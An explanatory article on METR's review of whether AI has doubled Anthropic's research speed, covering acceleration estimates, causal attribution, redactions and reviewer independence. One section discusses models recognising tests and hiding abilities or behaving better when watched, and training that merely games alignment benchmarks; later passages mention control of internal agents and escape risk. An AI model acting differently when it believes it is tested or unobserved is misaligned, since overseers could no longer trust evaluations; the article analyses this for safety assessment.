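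In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Although 1.97 is less than 2, "about 2" would have been a more informative description.

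Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. That estimate is compatible with the company's position in August, but it doesn't rule out that the threshold has been crossed, since a speedup of 2.5 is also "at least 1.5". The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speedup at 1.7.

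### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Its team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training methods, computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic refused a few of their data requests. METR was not paid, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

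METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It also made a broader judgment that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. These are the main estimates:

| Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Speedup in the Opus 5.5 system card |
| 1.7 | Acceleration in the Haiku 5.5 system card |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from an indicator in the private August report |
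| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Growth in AECI scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's judgment of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models |

The 95% interval reflects statistical uncertainty about the trend in the scores, but not the possibility that AECI measures the wrong thing. The range of 1.3 to 3 is wider because METR also considered interviews and other internal evidence, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret them. That range reflects informed opinion and has no confidence level.

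METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

### Whether the pace really changed

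The rise in AECI scores could come from one unusually good model rather than a lasting change of pace. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After adjusting for the jump, he estimates an acceleration of about 1.4.

Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year, and one large training run adds an extra 8 points. Scores would rise by 18 points that year, which looks like a 1.8-fold acceleration. If the old pace then resumed, the total gain after two years would be 28 points, and the apparent acceleration would fall to 1.4-fold. If the faster pace continued instead, the total would be 36 points. A year of data around a large jump therefore can't distinguish a one-time gain from a lasting change of pace very well, but another year of data could.

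METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the data and method, according to Bot Mutiny, though Rodriguez says almost every version came out around 2. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, which matches Ord's result but comes from a different calculation. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, its competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

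The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli had expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced. The check is useful because it didn't depend on access from Anthropic, though public data can't show what happened inside the company.

Even if the scores did start rising faster, the models' usefulness may not have improved at the same rate. AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that a program or a model can check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. It could also understate progress. Rodriguez says METR points out that growth in models' maths scores has not sped up much, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Taking a ratio of two growth rates also assumes that points on the index are evenly spaced, which benchmark scores alone can't establish.

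### Whether AI caused it

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic was using more computing power, but its use had also been growing before October 2025. New data, hiring or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. Rodriguez says these don't explain why it has lasted, but METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

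A new kind of model can make scores rise faster even if AI does little of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models had already appeared during METR's comparison period, so their arrival alone doesn't explain the later change at Anthropic, but improvements in how the company trains them might.

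The timing does suggest a role for AI. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also told METR that they could now try many more ideas, and one said they had found promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". These accounts describe a believable mechanism, but they don't show how much of the improvement would have happened without AI.

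In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In a 2025 trial, METR had found that software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, even though they believed the tools sped them up. Those tools were much older, but people may still be bad at judging how much time AI saves them.

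Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a more concrete way to state such claims. A fourfold speedup would mean that the company would be just as well off without AI if its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour. The author thought Mythos was very unlikely to provide a speedup that large. People may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, such as coding, and forgetting the time they spend in meetings or waiting for experiments.

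A twelvefold gain on some tasks could still be compatible with a doubling overall. If AI makes a share *s* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/12)

With *s* at 55%, the result is about 2, so a researcher could truthfully report a huge gain on half of the work even though the whole project moved only twice as fast.

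METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure. The figure doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. AI still contributes mostly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

The 80% affects whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. If the earlier pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other causes contributed 0.2. Without the extra help from AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives:

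| Total acceleration | Pace without the extra help from AI | Speedup due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

By this calculation, AI may not yet have doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, even though total progress has doubled. But AI was probably already helping before October 2025. If it had made research 20% faster in that period, the 1.7 would become 2.0. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on small differences in what counts as the starting point.

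OpenAI's evidence makes it less certain that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones, although many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Anthropic may be getting more out of its models, or part of its acceleration may have another cause. Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee that a company's research will move twice as fast.

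### What public tests miss

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

The unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly. This makes it harder to argue, as one could from the public models alone, that Mythos brought a single jump and that progress then continued at its old pace. But there are only three unreleased models, and their own training runs may have been unusual.

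Public evaluations also lag behind the models a company can use. A model that finished training in July was about four months old when METR published its findings. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's time horizon would more than double in that period. Developers can also run their own models on far more computing power than outside testers can afford. Tests of released models are right for ordinary users, but a company can use a new model in its research, or lose control of it, before anyone outside has tested it.

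### When a model may recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may hide an ability or behave better than usual. This mainly weakens reassuring results, because the model may have followed the rules only because it recognised the test. If it breaks a rule, we still know that it sometimes does so.

Suppose 10% of models would misbehave in real use, a test exposes 90% of those, and safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of misbehaving in real use. If the models that would misbehave recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, that chance rises to about 6%. If they always recognise it, the chance is 10%, the same as before the test.

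Training can cause the same problem. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour in general or only taught it to do well on these benchmarks. Records of ordinary work are less prone to this problem, though a model may also act differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

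### The missing evidence

Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's report, and let METR disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says this forces the public to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

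Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its safety policy. Rodriguez later reported that Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do.

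McCandlish's argument is reasonable for technical methods. If a new training technique explains part of the speedup, publishing it could make the whole industry move faster. But the argument is less persuasive for evidence that describes only the size of the speedup, such as a survey result. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was of each kind.

The redactions also make the dispute over Ord's estimate harder to settle. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. METR does say the redacted evidence made it take a doubling more seriously. But Ord can't examine that evidence, so Shlegeris's reply gives readers a reason to trust METR and no way to check whether Ord is wrong.

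METR's earlier work shows that an inside review doesn't always require so much secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But that review was about whether agents could escape control, so its evidence may have revealed less about how to build a better model.

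#### Whether METR is independent enough

METR depends on companies for access, which they can refuse, so critics have questioned whether it can act as a check on Anthropic, according to Mother Jones. A co-author of the report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and METR has since changed its rules to require recusal in such cases. No METR employee owned shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR acknowledges that some staff have close social ties to people at AI companies.

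None of this shows that METR changed its findings. METR contradicted Anthropic's public position, saying that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). It had considered a large acceleration unlikely beforehand, because research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

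It is also unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. A finding of twofold acceleration brings demands for stronger safeguards, but it may appeal to investors shortly before a company sells shares. Even if everyone involved acted honestly, a reviewer that companies can refuse to invite back has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. This should make it easier to notice changes between reports, but the access continues at the company's discretion and is not a legal right to inspect.

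### Deciding with conflicting or secret evidence

METR recommends that assessments of the risk of losing control of AI cover three subjects. The first is how much AI speeds up a developer's progress. The second is control, meaning whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. The third is alignment, which includes studying incidents inside the company and whether training may be hiding signs of worse behaviour.

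A company should therefore not base its decision on the acceleration figure alone. An acceleration of 1.7 at a company that can't tell what its agents are doing could be more dangerous than one of 2.2 at a company that can. The figure mainly indicates how quickly the other assessments will go out of date.

A strict cutoff at 2 also works badly when the estimate is 1.9 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The company should then act as if it had crossed the line whenever acting too late would be more than 1.5 times as bad as acting too early (0.6/0.4). Security against theft seems to meet that condition easily, since extra security costs money but a stolen model can't be recovered. Security also takes time to build, which is another reason to start before the estimate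 reaches 2.

This argument doesn't depend on how the dispute between Ord and METR is settled. Even at 1.4, progress is faster than Anthropic's older safety plans would have assumed, and METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more data. A company could reasonably increase its monitoring and security now and reconsider when it has another few months of scores.

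Secret evidence should carry some weight, particularly when the reviewer has described what it saw and disclosed what it had to leave out. But secret evidence is a better basis for steps that a company can reverse, such as delaying a training run, than for permanent rules for a whole industry. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if they depend on opaque judgment, because other researchers need to see which evidence led to which conclusion.

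Others can check evidence that isn't fully public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies could share the most sensitive measures only with governments or outside auditors. If two groups examined the same confidential data separately, their agreement would be much more convincing than METR's judgment alone. They would need to reach their conclusions before discussing them with each other, and the company should not be able to choose both groups.
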